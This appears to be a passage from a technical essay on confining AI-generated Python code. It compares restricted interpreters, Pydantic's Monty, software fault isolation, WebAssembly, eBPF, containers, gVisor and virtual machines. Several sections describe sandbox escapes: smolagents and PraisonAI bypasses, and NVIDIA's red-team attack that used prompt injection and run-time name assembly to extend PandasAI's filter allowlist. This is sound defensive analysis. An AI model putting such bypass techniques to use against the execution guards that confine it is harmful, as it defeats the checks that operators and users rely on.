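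D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, objected that the number of lines was irrelevant because confined code can't call arbitrary lines of C, only the methods that Python offers. Text strings have 44 of these, not counting those whose names begin with an underscore. He argued that Jon could audit all 44, keep the ones that only return text, and block any that give access to a table of names. He accepted that a memory error in the C code would be a threat, but otherwise he thought what happened inside a method didn't matter.

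D'Aprano was right that exposure depends on what the confined code can reach, and a language with a small enough interface could pass an audit on that basis. But such an audit is harder than it looks. Stinner had found in a few minutes that the formatting method could read an object's attributes, though he said this wasn't a full escape. An auditor who looked at return types would approve the method because it returns only text, but that text can contain information from a forbidden attribute. GitLab's advisory on PraisonAI concerns the same method.

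In *PEP 551*, a Python design document, Dower (2017) also advised administrators not to build a sandbox within the Python runtime or rely on static analysis, which includes pre-run checks, to verify untrusted code. He recommended either running unrestricted Python with "at least hypervisor-level isolation", meaning a virtual machine, or preventing unauthorised code from starting. This goes further than Stinner, who accepted restrictions enforced by the kernel. PEP 551 isn't official policy, however. Dower withdrew it, and a note at the top now refers readers to their own security experts.

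PEP 578, by contrast, has final status. Hooks that receive its audit events can abort an operation, and Dower acknowledges that this allows "some level of sandboxing", but he intended them mainly for logging. He thinks detecting an intruder matters more than early prevention, because an attacker who is blocked will usually try something harder to detect.

Some people used the hooks as a sandbox anyway. In 2021, the organisers of a hacking contest built a challenge on them, and Python's security team received several vulnerability reports as a result. On Python's bug tracker, Stinner, posting as vstinner (2021), compared the use of audit events to whack-a-mole. He argued that the events form a blocklist, so any operation without one can be a way to take over the application. He considered this perfectly acceptable for a logging tool and asked only that it be documented.

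### Hugging Face's smolagents

Developers of AI agents have since adopted the same idea. Hugging Face publishes smolagents, a library for agents that act by writing Python. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the library's local executor works through the code's syntax tree one operation at a time, as STELP does, instead of passing the code to the ordinary interpreter. It refuses any operation that its developers haven't defined and any import that the user hasn't authorised. It also limits the total number of operations, which stops endless loops. Because harmless packages can hold references to dangerous ones, it refuses subpackages whose names match a list of dangerous patterns. In a post, Hugging Face announced a further layer that would inspect every value returned during a run and block dangerous functions and modules.

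This design is much stronger than a blocklist on `open`. But according to NVD's *CVE-2025-5120*, attackers could still use permitted modules and functions to run arbitrary code in version 1.14.0, despite checks before and during the run. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 1.17.0.

Another hole came from an incomplete check on double-underscore attributes, and Hugging Face changed the code again. NVD's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) notes that an attacker would first need a prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code. According to MITRE's *Sandbox escape in smolagents Local Python execution environment via dunder attributes* (2025), the hole affected versions before 1.21.0, including the release with the earlier fix. No exploitation was known when the record appeared.

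Users can also weaken the executor by allowing more modules. Its default allowlist contains 11, mostly for mathematics, text, dates and collections of data. In *Autonomous AI Agents*, Williams (2025), a security consultant, examined an example from Hugging Face's own course on agents, which had more than 100,000 enrolments. The example added six packages, including `pandas` and `numpy`, without a warning. Both can read and write files, so the code doesn't need a hidden reference to reach the disk. Williams found that suitable prompts could sometimes make a model use the permitted packages to read and write files on the machine, potentially allowing an attacker to overwrite the agent's own program. Williams recommends keeping the default list and giving the agent narrow, purpose-built tools for everything else.

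Hugging Face has always been fairly frank about these limits. *Secure code execution*, which dates from around version 1.9, reported that the company had never observed any damage in its own use, but admitted that no local Python sandbox could be completely secure. For example, an agent allowed to use an image library could fill the disk by saving thousands of pictures. The newer *Python code executors* states that the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and that users should run untrusted code in a remote executor, for which smolagents supports containers and several commercial services. The documentation still lists restricted imports and built-in functions, along with a default time limit of 30 seconds. NVD, by contrast, described CVE-2025-5120 as undermining a "core security boundary", which is more than Hugging Face now claims the executor provides.

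### NVIDIA's attack on PandasAI

PandasAI is a library that turns questions about a table of data into Python code and runs it. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to test them, found the library in an internal analytics tool. PandasAI filtered the generated code before running it, but the team got past the filter by calling functions in libraries that the permitted libraries had imported, according to NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*.

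Before the team's code could reach the filter, their prompt had to get past an instruction meant to keep the conversation on approved topics, influence the values that the tool extracted from it, and get the model to return the code as its answer. In another demonstration, the team replaced the model with a stand-in that always returned hostile code, so that the test of the filter didn't depend on whether a particular model could be tricked. That code assembled a forbidden name at run time and added an entry to the filter's own list of permitted attributes. If a program can extend the allowlist that restricts it, the filter fails Anderson's requirement that the check be tamper-proof, however carefully the original list was written.

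The repair took several rounds. An outside researcher had publicly reported a problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and PandasAI's maintainers released a fix within three weeks. The fix blocked the attack NVIDIA had demonstrated, but in November NVIDIA sent them an updated attack that showed other ways through. The maintainers also added a component that uses a language model to check whether the code is safe, and an extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA considers the language-model check bypassable. Rice's theorem applies to a language model as to any other checker, and an attacker can also try to influence the model's output through the code being checked.

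### What patching achieves

Developers can respond to each of these cases by fixing the hole. D'Aprano made the best argument for this in the 2016 debate. He said Jon would fix whatever Stinner found, somebody would find something else, and Jon would fix that too or give up. He argued that security works this way everywhere, and that it was unfair to hold Jon to a higher standard than Apple or the Linux kernel developers, whose products also have exploitable bugs.

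A recent example is PraisonAI, a framework that by default runs generated code in a separate process with a shortened table of built-in functions and a blocklist of attributes. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-39888*, published in April 2026, the blocklist for this process contained only 11 attribute names, although PraisonAI blocked more than 30 when it ran code directly. The shorter list omitted the four attributes that code can use to get from an error back to the real built-in functions. Stinner had closed the same kind of route in pysandbox in 2013. PraisonAI's maintainers fixed the hole in version 1.5.115.

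*CVE-2026-47392*, a July 2026 record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described another complete bypass of the same function. It worked even after three earlier holes had been fixed: the route through errors, the use of a modified text type, and the run-time attribute lookup that the syntax-tree filter had missed. The new bypass started from an ordinary built-in function that the sandbox left available, and again used a name assembled at run time. PraisonAI fixed it in version 4.6.40.

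These fixes were worth making. Each one stops attackers who copy a published method and makes the next attack harder, because the attacker has to find a new route. A patched blocklist may be enough for code that is careless but not hostile.

But a series of fixes doesn't guarantee protection against hostile code, because nobody knows how many routes remain. A blocklist leaves open any route the developers haven't thought of, and a new version of Python or of a permitted library can add more. An allowlist of modules has a milder form of the same problem, since each approved module also gives the code access to everything that module refers to. Fixes that ban further features also make the language less useful, as Stinner found.

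D'Aprano's comparison with the kernel is only partly right. Kernels have bugs, and their developers keep patching them. But those developers intend the kernel to keep processes apart, so if one process gains forbidden access to another's memory, that is a bug they can fix. When confined Python code follows a reference from an error to a built-in function, Python is usually working as intended. CPython's maintainers then have nothing to repair, and the sandbox's author must forbid something the language deliberately provides. Memory errors are different because they are bugs in the interpreter, which its maintainers can fix.

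We can't estimate how often in-process sandboxes fail from the published cases, because vulnerability databases record only the ones that failed and that somebody examined. But the cases do show what several maintainers did after patching. According to NVD, Agenta's developers first removed `numpy` from the allowlist, in version 0.48.1, and by version 0.60 had replaced the RestrictedPython sandbox with a different way of running the code. PandasAI's maintainers added their container extension. Even D'Aprano, while defending Jon's experiment, thought that a practical sandbox might need both an allowlist and an operating-system jail.

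## Can a programming language confine hostile code?

Most of the restricted Pythons described so far try to hide powers that the interpreter already has. The alternative is to begin with an interpreter that can't open files, start programs or reach the network, and have the harness add the few powers a job needs.

When Stinner gave up on pysandbox in 2013, other developers on the mailing list suggested a small, well-defined subset of Python with its own validating compiler. They also recalled earlier work on a Python that would use capabilities. A capability is a specific power explicitly given to code, which has no other powers. Agrawal (2026), in *Why, and how you need to sandbox AI-Generated Code*, compares a blocklist to giving a visitor a master key and a list of ten thousand forbidden rooms. Capabilities are like giving the visitor keys to only the three rooms they need.

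A few languages follow this principle throughout. In E, which dates from the late 1990s, a program can use an object only if it created the object or received a reference to it from something it could already use. A function that summarises a CSV file would receive an object whose only method reads that file, because E has no `open` that every program can call. Joe-E applies the same principle to Java, with a checker that rejects programs outside a safe subset. Ordinary Python can't enforce this principle, because reflection lets a program reach objects it neither created nor received.

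### How Monty works

Monty is a Python interpreter that the company Pydantic wrote in Rust to run model-generated code. It shares no code with CPython's core, so there are no dangerous functions to remove. Pydantic's *Security Model* describes it as a language-level sandbox, without a container, a system-call filter or a virtual machine. If a harness lets the CSV function read one folder and nothing else, a run goes roughly like this.

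1. The harness takes a worker, a separate process containing Monty, from a pool. It makes the folder available to the code, read-only, under an invented path such as `/data`. It can also list functions of its own that the code may call.
2. Monty translates the code into bytecode, a series of simple instructions for its own interpreter.
3. The interpreter carries out the instructions. They can add numbers, build lists and call functions, but none of them opens a file, starts a process or contacts another machine.
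4. When the code calls `open`, the interpreter suspends the program and sends out a description of the operation it wants.
5. A component on the harness's side checks whether the path lies in the folder, and reads the file if it does. For any other path, the harness can supply an answer itself or let the call fail.
6. The interpreter resumes the program with the result, as if `open` had returned normally.

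Calls to the harness's own functions work the same way. In an example from Pydantic (2026), the code calls `greet(name)`, and the harness receives the function's name and the argument "Ada". The harness returns "hello Ada", and the code continues. The harness can also save the suspended program and resume it later, for instance after a person approves the request.

This design removes the main weakness of restricted Python. No chain of references leads to a function that opens a network connection, because, as Pydantic puts it, "the capability does not exist in the bytecode VM". Monty can also provide `eval` and `exec`, which most of the guards described earlier ban, because the text they run becomes bytecode with the same limits.

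The harness can also pass in objects. In one of Pydantic's examples, the code receives a bank account. It can read the owner and balance and call `withdraw`, but not `close`. If a permitted method returns another object, the call fails unless the harness has set rules for that object too. This stops code from automatically reaching other objects through an allowed one, as it could through allowed modules in Agenta's sandbox.

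A typical runtime guard, such as AIBugBench's, works out where a path leads and then lets the operation proceed, which can give another process a brief chance to swap a link. Monty opens the folder once and carries out every later operation relative to it, so a swapped link can't lead outside the folder.

By default, code running in Monty can read the clock and use random numbers seeded from the operating system. A harness can freeze the clock and fix the seed, which helps produce the repeatable scores that benchmarks need.

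The correct version of the CSV function can run with Monty's `csv` and `statistics` modules. The deleting version fails because the folder is read-only, and the stealing version can access neither the credentials nor a network. The looping version may keep running unless the harness's author sets a limit, because a local pool has no overall deadline by default. Pydantic recommends setting both a deadline and an execution-time limit for untrusted code.

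### What Monty leaves to the harness

Functions that the harness supplies run outside Monty with all of the harness's permissions. If one of them fetches any web address it receives, the untrusted code can use it to reach the whole network. Pydantic guarantees only that the code cannot reach anything it was not given, and tells developers to validate the arguments to these functions like any other untrusted input.

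An older project, the sandboxed version of the alternative Python interpreter PyPy, had much the same design. It sends all system access through a host application in a separate process, according to Coghlan's *Reviving restricted mode* (2014). Stinner had heard that users must write their own policy for these requests and that this was very hard. Coghlan agreed that the policy was the difficult part. He wrote that a sandbox that denies everything is relatively easy to build but relatively useless, and that any access a policy allows can often be turned into more access than its author intended. Capabilities reduce this problem to a list of functions that a developer can read through, but they don't remove it. They also don't address what hostile code can do with powers that the harness meant to grant.

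Monty also reuses each worker process, by default for up to 1,000 sessions. If hostile code took over a worker, it could read data from later sessions until the pool replaced that worker. Pydantic advises setting the limit to one session when users don't trust each other.

The interpreter runs in a worker process because it can fail. Pydantic acknowledges that no Monty process can be fully crash-proof against adversarial input. When a worker crashes, the pool replaces it and the harness keeps running. Workers start with no environment variables (apart from one harmless setting on Windows), and the harness treats every message from a worker as untrusted.

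But a separate process is not an OS sandbox, so hostile code that takes control of a worker on the user's machine can do anything the user's account can do. Pydantic also offers a remote version. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, an attacker who escapes from it reaches the machine that runs Monty, not the one that runs the agent.

### Verifiers and linters

An interpreter like Monty carries out every step of a program itself, so it can control each one, but this makes long calculations slow. Running the processor's own instructions is much faster, but the harness can do this safely without a separate process only if the instructions are guaranteed in advance to stay within bounds.

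A verifier accepts a program only if it can prove that the program is confined. A linter can't provide this assurance, because it rejects only the mistakes it was written to detect. A correct verifier never accepts an unconfined program, but Rice's theorem means that it will reject some harmless ones. A compiler can keep these rejections rare by generating code in a form that is easy to prove safe.

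Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues developed the best-known technique of this kind in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993). They designed it for programs made of closely cooperating modules, for which constant switching between separate processes was too slow. They kept an untrusted module in the same process as the rest of the program but gave it its own stretch of memory, called a fault domain, and modified its machine code so that it couldn't write or jump to any address outside it.

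One way to do this is to mask each address, which means forcing some of its bits to fixed values. Suppose the module owns the addresses from 20000000 to 2FFFFFFF in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits. Every address in this region begins with 2. The module tries to write to 7FFE1230, which belongs to the harness.

1. The first added instruction clears the leading digit, which gives 0FFE1230.
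2. The second sets the leading digit to 2, which gives 2FFE1230.
3. The write goes to 2FFE1230, inside the module's own region.

An address already in the region, such as 20001230, comes out unchanged. A hostile or buggy module can overwrite its own data but not the harness's memory. The masking instructions don't check whether an address is forbidden, so the attacker has no decision to influence.

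Hostile code might jump straight to the write and skip the masking. To guard against this, the technique reserves some of the processor's registers. Every masked write takes its address from a reserved register that only masking code may change, so even after an unexpected jump, the register still holds an address inside the region. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the original design reserved five of the processor's 32 registers.

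The verifier now only has to read the machine code and check that every risky write uses a reserved register and that nothing else changes those registers. It can do this without working out what the program does. The compiler doesn't have to be trusted, because even a hostile compiler's output must pass the same check. The trusted computing base therefore contains the small verifier instead of a large compiler, which makes it more feasible to meet Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. The University of Washington's notes raise the question of whether a small verifier is automatically trustworthy, and list two projects, PittSFIeld and RockSalt, whose developers mathematically proved properties of their verifiers.

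The 1993 technique suited processors whose instructions all have the same length. McCamant and Morrisett, in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*, adapted it to x86 processors, which are found in most PCs and have instructions of varying length. If a program jumps into the middle of such an instruction, the processor may read the remaining bytes as a different instruction, which the verifier never examined. Their system, PittSFIeld, divides the code into 16-byte blocks. No instruction may cross from one block to the next, and a mask forces every computed jump to the start of a block.

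Google's Native Client used the same approach, with 32-byte blocks, to let web pages in the Chrome browser run compiled programs. The masking slowed programs by an average of less than 7% on 64-bit x86 processors and less than 5% on ARM. Google later abandoned Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, which other browsers also supported.

### WebAssembly and eBPF

A Native Client program consisted of instructions for one type of processor. Lucco and Wahbe, who had worked on the 1993 technique, had already tried to avoid this limitation. *Omniware*, which they wrote with Sharp, described a system that could run the same compiled module on different machines and precisely control what it could access. WebAssembly, which the major browsers adopted in 2017, has the same aim.

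A WebAssembly module contains instructions for an imaginary processor, which the engine that runs the module translates into instructions for the real processor. Before translating them, the engine checks that each instruction receives data of the right type, that each jump leads to a permitted place, and that each call refers to a function that exists. WebAssembly has no instruction for making a system call, so a module can affect the outside world only through functions that the host supplies, much as in Monty.

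Validation can't determine in advance which memory addresses a module will use, so the engine enforces the limits at run time. The module has its own block of memory, with addresses starting at zero, and an access beyond the end stops the program. This makes bugs easier to find than masking, which would redirect the access to somewhere inside the block.

The Linux kernel contains a more ambitious verifier. A feature called eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. A mistake in one of these programs could crash the machine or expose all its memory. Before accepting a program, the verifier works through its possible paths and tracks the range of values each register could hold. If a program uses a number from a network packet as a position in a table, it must first compare that number with the size of the table, so that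 the verifier can determine the largest value that can reach the next instruction. The verifier rejects the program if any path could go outside the table, or if it can't establish that the program ends.

| System | Established before the run | Enforced during the run | Must work correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault isolation, Native Client | Risky writes and jumps go through a mask | The mask forces addresses into the region | Verifier and host functions |
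| WebAssembly | Types, jumps and calls are valid | Memory accesses stay in the module's block | Validator, compiler and host functions |
| eBPF | Every path stays within bounds and ends | Very little | Verifier, compiler and kernel functions |
| Monty | The code uses only supported syntax | The interpreter carries out every step | Interpreter and host functions |

The eBPF verifier makes most run-time checks unnecessary, so the programs it accepts run fast. But it has to analyze their arithmetic, which makes its code far more complicated than that of a verifier that looks for masking instructions.

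### V8 isolates

V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, can hold many isolates in one process, each with its own memory, variables and running code. Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, uses isolates because they start much faster than containers. Agrawal, who works at Cloudflare, estimates that an isolate starts in about one millisecond and a container in a few seconds.

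In Agrawal's design, the harness loads generated code into a new isolate and turns off the isolate's direct network access. It supplies only the objects that the task needs, such as one that queries a database for the current user's records and one that writes to a log. Each call to these objects goes back to trusted code, which checks the arguments. The isolate never receives the harness's secret keys. Agrawal warns that even with the network off, data can still leave through these objects or through the code's answer.

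Unlike the verifiers' isolation, V8's depends on the whole engine, which is millions of lines of code. JavaScript has no way to refer to arbitrary memory, but V8 compiles frequently used code into machine instructions as the program runs, and no small verifier checks those instructions.

### Bugs in the runtime

A language-level restriction is only as secure as the program that implements it. Pydantic tested Monty by putting it online with a secret inside and offering a reward for reading the secret. Pydantic reported in May 2026 that the contest received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses, and that the security researcher Owen Kwan obtained the secret within 48 hours.

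The hole was a memory error, the type of flaw that Rust is designed to prevent. Rust's compiler rejects code that might use memory incorrectly, but programmers can mark passages as "unsafe" and take responsibility for checking them. Monty's developers had done this to store Python objects more efficiently. Their code was safe only if the garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, never freed an object still in use. A bug in the garbage collector caused it to do so, and Kwan exploited the resulting error to run his own code. Pydantic fixed the garbage collector in version 0.0.16 and audited the remaining unsafe passages.

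Afterwards Pydantic said it had "more confidence than ever" in Monty and noted that over a million attacks had revealed only this one vulnerability. But many of those attacks were probably repeated or half-hearted, and their number matters less than the two days it took to find a complete break. Nobody escaped in the second round, which began at the end of May. That is encouraging, though Anderson distrusted this kind of evidence. In its report on the first round, Pydantic conceded that the garbage collector's design still didn't rule out the same kind of mistake.

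The contest changed how people thought about running Monty inside the harness's own process, as the first versions did. Prefect, a company whose software used Monty that way, pointed out that "a sandbox escape is a host compromise" in this arrangement. Pydantic published Prefect's statement when Prefect helped to fund the second round. Monty has since moved into worker processes, which adds little to the start-up time. In early 2026 Pydantic gave a start-up time of 0.004 milliseconds for the old arrangement. Pydantic's *Monty* now gives 0.8 milliseconds for a new sandbox and 195 for a local Docker container. The comparison with Docker favours Monty because its workers are already waiting in a pool, while the container starts from nothing.

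Larger engines have had similar problems. In September 2025 Google fixed a flaw in V8, CVE-2025-10585, that attackers were already exploiting. V8 had treated an object of one type as another, which can let a web page corrupt memory. Google's engineers expect more such errors, and have added a layer to V8 that confines the damage. V8 now stores many pointers as distances from the start of a reserved region, so that even if one is corrupted, it still points within that region. This applies something close to the 1993 idea to bugs in the engine itself.

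A WebAssembly engine can fail to confine a module that has passed validation. In 2023 Wasmtime's developers fixed CVE-2023-26489, a bug in how the widely used engine's compiler calculated addresses on x86 processors. The bug let a valid module read and write memory many gigabytes beyond its own block. WebAssembly engines usually validate a module before compiling it and don't check the resulting machine code. Native Client's verifier examined the final machine code, so it would normally have rejected a program with this kind of compiler error.

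The eBPF verifier has also had bugs. To save time, it skips a path through a program if it has already approved an equivalent one. Because of CVE-2023-2163, it wrongly treated some paths as equivalent and accepted programs that could read and write the kernel's memory. Many Linux distributions now allow only privileged users to load eBPF programs by default. So the kernel's developers still use the verifier, but they no longer rely on it alone to stop hostile users.

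A harness can also undermine a sound boundary. Pyodide, which is CPython compiled to WebAssembly, includes a bridge that lets Python code call JavaScript. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026), a tool called mcp-run-python ran generated code in Pyodide without restricting this bridge, so the code could reach the surrounding JavaScript environment and take over the server. WebAssembly's memory checks could not prevent this because the harness itself gave the code access to JavaScript.

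Defenders of language-level boundaries can reply that maintainers could fix all these engine bugs, unlike the reflection that caused problems for pysandbox. A small interpreter or verifier also exposes less code to attack than Linux does. These are good reasons to think that a language can confine hostile code in principle, but they don't establish that any particular runtime does so today, which is why many people put one boundary inside another. *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, 2026) describes getting Monty to work as a sandbox within a sandbox. Pydantic's commercial version adds operating-system isolation.

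### Leaks through the processor

Even a runtime without bugs can leak data to the code it confines, because both use the same processor. Spectre, a family of attacks published in January 2018, exploits the way modern processors run instructions early based on predictions. When a program checks whether a position lies within a table, the processor may predict that the check will succeed and read the memory before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the result, but the read can leave traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. Code that times its own later reads can sometimes use those traces to work out the discarded value.

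The program never officially reads beyond the table, so a verifier's proof remains true. But the proof covers only the instructions' results, and the secret leaks through their timing. This is a particular problem for language-level boundaries because the untrusted code and the secrets are often in the same process, where no page table separates them.

V8's developers tried to block the leaks with software changes, but by 2019 they had concluded that untrusted code could, in principle, use Spectre to read all of its process's memory. Chrome now relies mainly on running different websites in separate processes. Some variants of Spectre can also cross process boundaries, but the kernel and the processor can defend against these, for example by clearing the record of earlier guesses when switching between programs.

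Some defenses against speculative-execution attacks work within a single process, but they are partial. Masking uses arithmetic to keep an address inside the permitted region, with no branch for the processor to predict, so even a speculative read stays inside the region. Other variants of the attack misdirect the program's jumps, which a mask on reads doesn't prevent. Cloudflare has kept many customers' isolates in the same process. To make timing harder, it stops their clock while they compute and doesn't let them run several threads at once. It also moves suspicious programs into a process of their own. Pydantic calls the time of day a weak capability for the same reason, and lets the harness freeze it. An attacker without a clock may still be able to measure time another way, such as by timing responses from outside, but this is much slower.

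Keeping secrets out of the process is a more reliable protection. Monty's workers start with an empty environment, so it holds no access tokens to leak. The current session's data remains exposed to the code, but the code usually has access to it anyway.

### Code that needs libraries

Much of Python's usefulness comes from its libraries, and a language that starts with nothing lacks them. Monty doesn't support third-party packages such as `pandas`, according to Pydantic's *Limitations*. If a model writes its CSV function with `pandas`, as many would, the import fails. Monty omits standard modules such as `socket`, `subprocess` and `ctypes` because they would breach the sandbox, while others, including `enum`, `io` and `logging`, haven't been implemented yet. Monty also rejects some common syntax, including `yield`, which produces a series of values one at a time, and `del`, which removes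 a variable or an entry in a dictionary.

Pydantic answers that models can do a great deal with a small language and good functions to call. A harness can offer part of a library through such functions. In an example from early 2026, Pydantic wanted an agent to collect prices from web pages, which requires a library for searching the pages' HTML. The library ran in the harness, and the generated code received simple objects that held the text and offered a few search methods. But somebody has to write this layer for every library. The library also runs with the harness's full authority while processing whatever hostile code sends it, so a flaw in the library becomes a flaw in the sandbox.

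V8 isolates have comparable limits, since they can run JavaScript, Python and WebAssembly but not arbitrary compiled programs. In Agrawal's second application, an agent creates animations for users. The agent has to copy a starter project, install packages and keep a web server running for the preview, so he gives each user a container. He recommends choosing separately for each step of an agent's work, with an isolate for a short generated function and a container for a step that needs files, processes or packages.

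Pydantic has reached a similar conclusion. It launched Monty under the title "you probably don't need a full sandbox", but has built a separate sandbox that runs full CPython and lets users install any package.

### Java's Security Manager

Java is the largest experiment so far with a language-level boundary, and its developers have ended that experiment. In the 1990s, web pages could contain small Java programs, called applets, which ran on the visitor's computer. Java's runtime verified their bytecode to ensure they couldn't misuse memory, and a component called the Security Manager controlled what they could do. Before a library function opened a file, for example, it called the Security Manager, which normally checked every function in the chain of calls that had led there. If any came from code without the necessary permission, the request failed.

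JEP 411, a Java design document from 2021, marked the Security Manager for removal, and its successor, JEP 486, permanently disabled it in Java 24 (2025). The reasons were mostly practical. Browsers no longer supported applets, and few people had ever used the Security Manager on servers. Its permissions were hard to set up, because to forbid one action, an administrator had to list everything else the program was allowed to do. Libraries needed special code to work under it, and the checks slowed programs down. Java's developers had to maintain the checks in more than a thousand functions and consider them whenever they added a feature. The documents direct people who need a sandbox to containers, virtual machines and the operating system's own mechanisms.

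Attackers had also repeatedly escaped Java's sandbox. In January 2013, after attackers began widely exploiting one such flaw, the US government's computer emergency team advised people to disable Java in their browsers.

The experiment is weaker evidence against Monty or WebAssembly than it may seem. Java's standard library had all the usual powers, and each dangerous function had to call a permission check, so one missing check could open a hole. The Security Manager was therefore another case of subtraction, although the verifier beneath it worked on the opposite principle. A WebAssembly host has to guard only the functions it chooses to let a module import, rather than a whole standard library.

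The complaint about permissions is harder to answer. Coghlan also raised it about PyPy's sandbox, arguing that somebody has to decide exactly what a program may do and that few people manage this for a large program with many libraries. The task is much easier for a generated thirty-line function that needs one file and returns one table.

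## What do operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines guarantee?

A summary function that imports `pandas` fails in Monty but runs unchanged in an OS sandbox or a virtual machine. Either can confine a compiled library as firmly as Python code, because both kinds of code must go through a kernel to open a file.

The version of the function that steals credentials tries to open `~/.aws/credentials`, a file in the user's home folder that contains keys to an Amazon cloud account. The kernel's ordinary permission check allows this, so blocking it requires another restriction.

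### Filters on a single process

Linux's seccomp feature (short for "secure computing") can check every system call a process makes before the kernel acts on it. The harness loads a small filter into the kernel, which the process can't remove and any child process inherits. Seccomp originally permitted only four system calls: reading and writing files that were already open, exiting, and returning from a signal handler.

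*Running Untrusted Python Code* describes a small web service that works this way. A new Python process restricts itself, then executes the visitor's code. The filter lets the code write to its two output streams and rejects forbidden calls with "operation not permitted". The stealing version may still recover the real `open` through reflection, but the kernel blocks the system call that `open` has to make.

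The correct version fails too, because the filter can't distinguish between files. It can check only the system call's number and the values in the processor's registers. For `open`, a register holds the memory address of the path, and the filter can't read the path from that address. Even if it could, the check wouldn't be safe, because another thread could change the path afterward. A strict seccomp filter therefore suits a harness that reads the CSV file itself and passes the contents to the function.

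Landlock, a newer Linux feature, can allow access to some files and block others. Without needing administrator rights, a process gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations it needs in each, then permanently gives up the rest. When the stealing version calls `open`, the kernel follows the path to the credentials file and refuses because no rule covers it. A link with a harmless name doesn't get around this, because the kernel checks the file the link leads to. Landlock doesn't revoke access to files that are already open, so the harness has to close those before the code starts.

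On macOS, a system called Seatbelt does similar checks in the kernel, following a profile that the harness supplies. Coding agents start it with the `sandbox-exec` command (*Harness Engineering*, 2026).

With all three mechanisms, the trusted computing base consists of the whole host kernel, the processor and the program that writes the rules. The untrusted code can still use every file and system call that the rules permit, and each permitted call could reach a kernel bug.

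### Sandlock

Writing good seccomp and Landlock rules by hand is laborious. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that writes them from a single policy and also handles decisions that neither mechanism can make alone.

1. Sandlock creates a child process, which gives up access to files and network ports through Landlock and then installs a seccomp filter.
2. The child waits until a supervisor, running in the parent process, has attached itself to the filter. Only then does the untrusted program start.
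3. The kernel decides most requests by itself. It refuses the credentials file under the Landlock rules.
4. Some requests depend on details that appear only at run time, such as the address of a machine the program wants to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the program and notifies the supervisor.
5. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy, and makes the connection itself from that copy. The program can't substitute another address after the check.

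If Sandlock can't make a decision safely, it denies the request. It also won't start on Linux versions before 6.12, because their Landlock lacks some of the rules Sandlock needs and running anyway would silently weaken the policy.

Sandlock can also hold back a program's changes to files until the program ends, then show them to the user, apply them or discard them. This helps with the deleting version, because the user may notice its mistake only after it has run. A harness can also split a job into stages with different rules. In one example from Wang and Zheng, the first program reads a private CSV file and passes the text to a second program, which can't open the file itself.

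On a small six-core machine, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time. Redis, a widely used database, handled about as many requests inside Sandlock as outside, but about 76% as many inside Docker, the most common container software. When the supervisor has to check a network message, it adds about 35 microseconds to a round trip that normally takes 20.

Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of the rules, such as reading a forbidden file, contacting a forbidden machine and starting too many processes, and all ten gave the right result. The checks show that the kernel receives the policy correctly, but none was an attempt to break out, and Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model. They recommend a microVM instead for hostile code from several customers on one machine.

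### Containers

Containers use Linux namespaces to give a group of processes its own view of the file tree, the process list, the network and a few other things. If code in a container tries to open `~/.aws/credentials`, the kernel looks in the container's file tree and reports that no such file exists, so no rule is needed to block access to it. Control groups, the other main component, limit how much memory and processor time the group can use.

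This protection depends on what the harness puts into the container. If the harness mounts the user's home folder, making it visible inside the container, it also exposes the credentials stored there. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns against mounting the folders `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` and `~/.config`, and notes that even a folder of source code often contains passwords in files such as `.env`. Mounting such a folder read-only prevents code from deleting the files but doesn't prevent it from stealing their contents.

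A default container also gives the code a lot of access. Anthropic provides a stricter configuration that runs the code as an ordinary user instead of an administrator, makes the container's system files read-only and cuts off network access. It also supplies a seccomp filter, because Docker's default filter blocks only about 44 of Linux's more than 300 system calls.

Every system call a container is allowed to make still goes to the host's kernel. According to *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on starting virtual machines faster, a single flaw in that kernel can expose all the customers whose containers share the server. A container's trusted computing base is therefore at least as large as a Landlock sandbox's, and it also includes the software that sets up the container.

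### gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a second, smaller kernel, called the Sentry, between the container and the host's kernel. The Sentry is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. When the stealing version calls `open`, the call goes to the Sentry instead of the host's kernel. The Sentry searches the files that the harness supplied and reports that the credentials file doesn't exist.

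To attack the host's kernel, hostile code would first have to exploit a flaw in gVisor's Sentry. Its access would still be limited, because gVisor runs the Sentry under a seccomp filter. The Sentry and the host's kernel both belong to the trusted computing base, but the confined code can reach far less of the kernel's code than it could from an ordinary container.

How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the code does. Pure calculation makes no system calls, so it runs at full speed. Anthropic estimates that simple system calls take about twice as long, and that programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made reading files in sequence 20 to 40% slower. These delays had little effect on the agents, because each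 request to the language model took between half a second and three seconds. Some programs also fail in gVisor because they use a part of Linux that it doesn't reproduce exactly.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the code its own complete kernel, the guest kernel, which runs on virtual hardware. Software called a hypervisor provides this hardware and shares out the real processor and memory. On Linux, one part of the hypervisor, KVM, belongs to the host's kernel, and the other is an ordinary program that imitates devices such as disks and network cards.

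When the stealing version calls `open` here, the processor enters the guest kernel, which searches the virtual disk and finds no credentials. The host may have to supply data from that disk, but it doesn't look up the file. If the code then exploits a bug to take over the guest kernel, it can read everything on the virtual disk, but the user's credentials still aren't there. It can't access the host's memory either, because the guest's memory addresses go through a second set of page tables that only the host controls.

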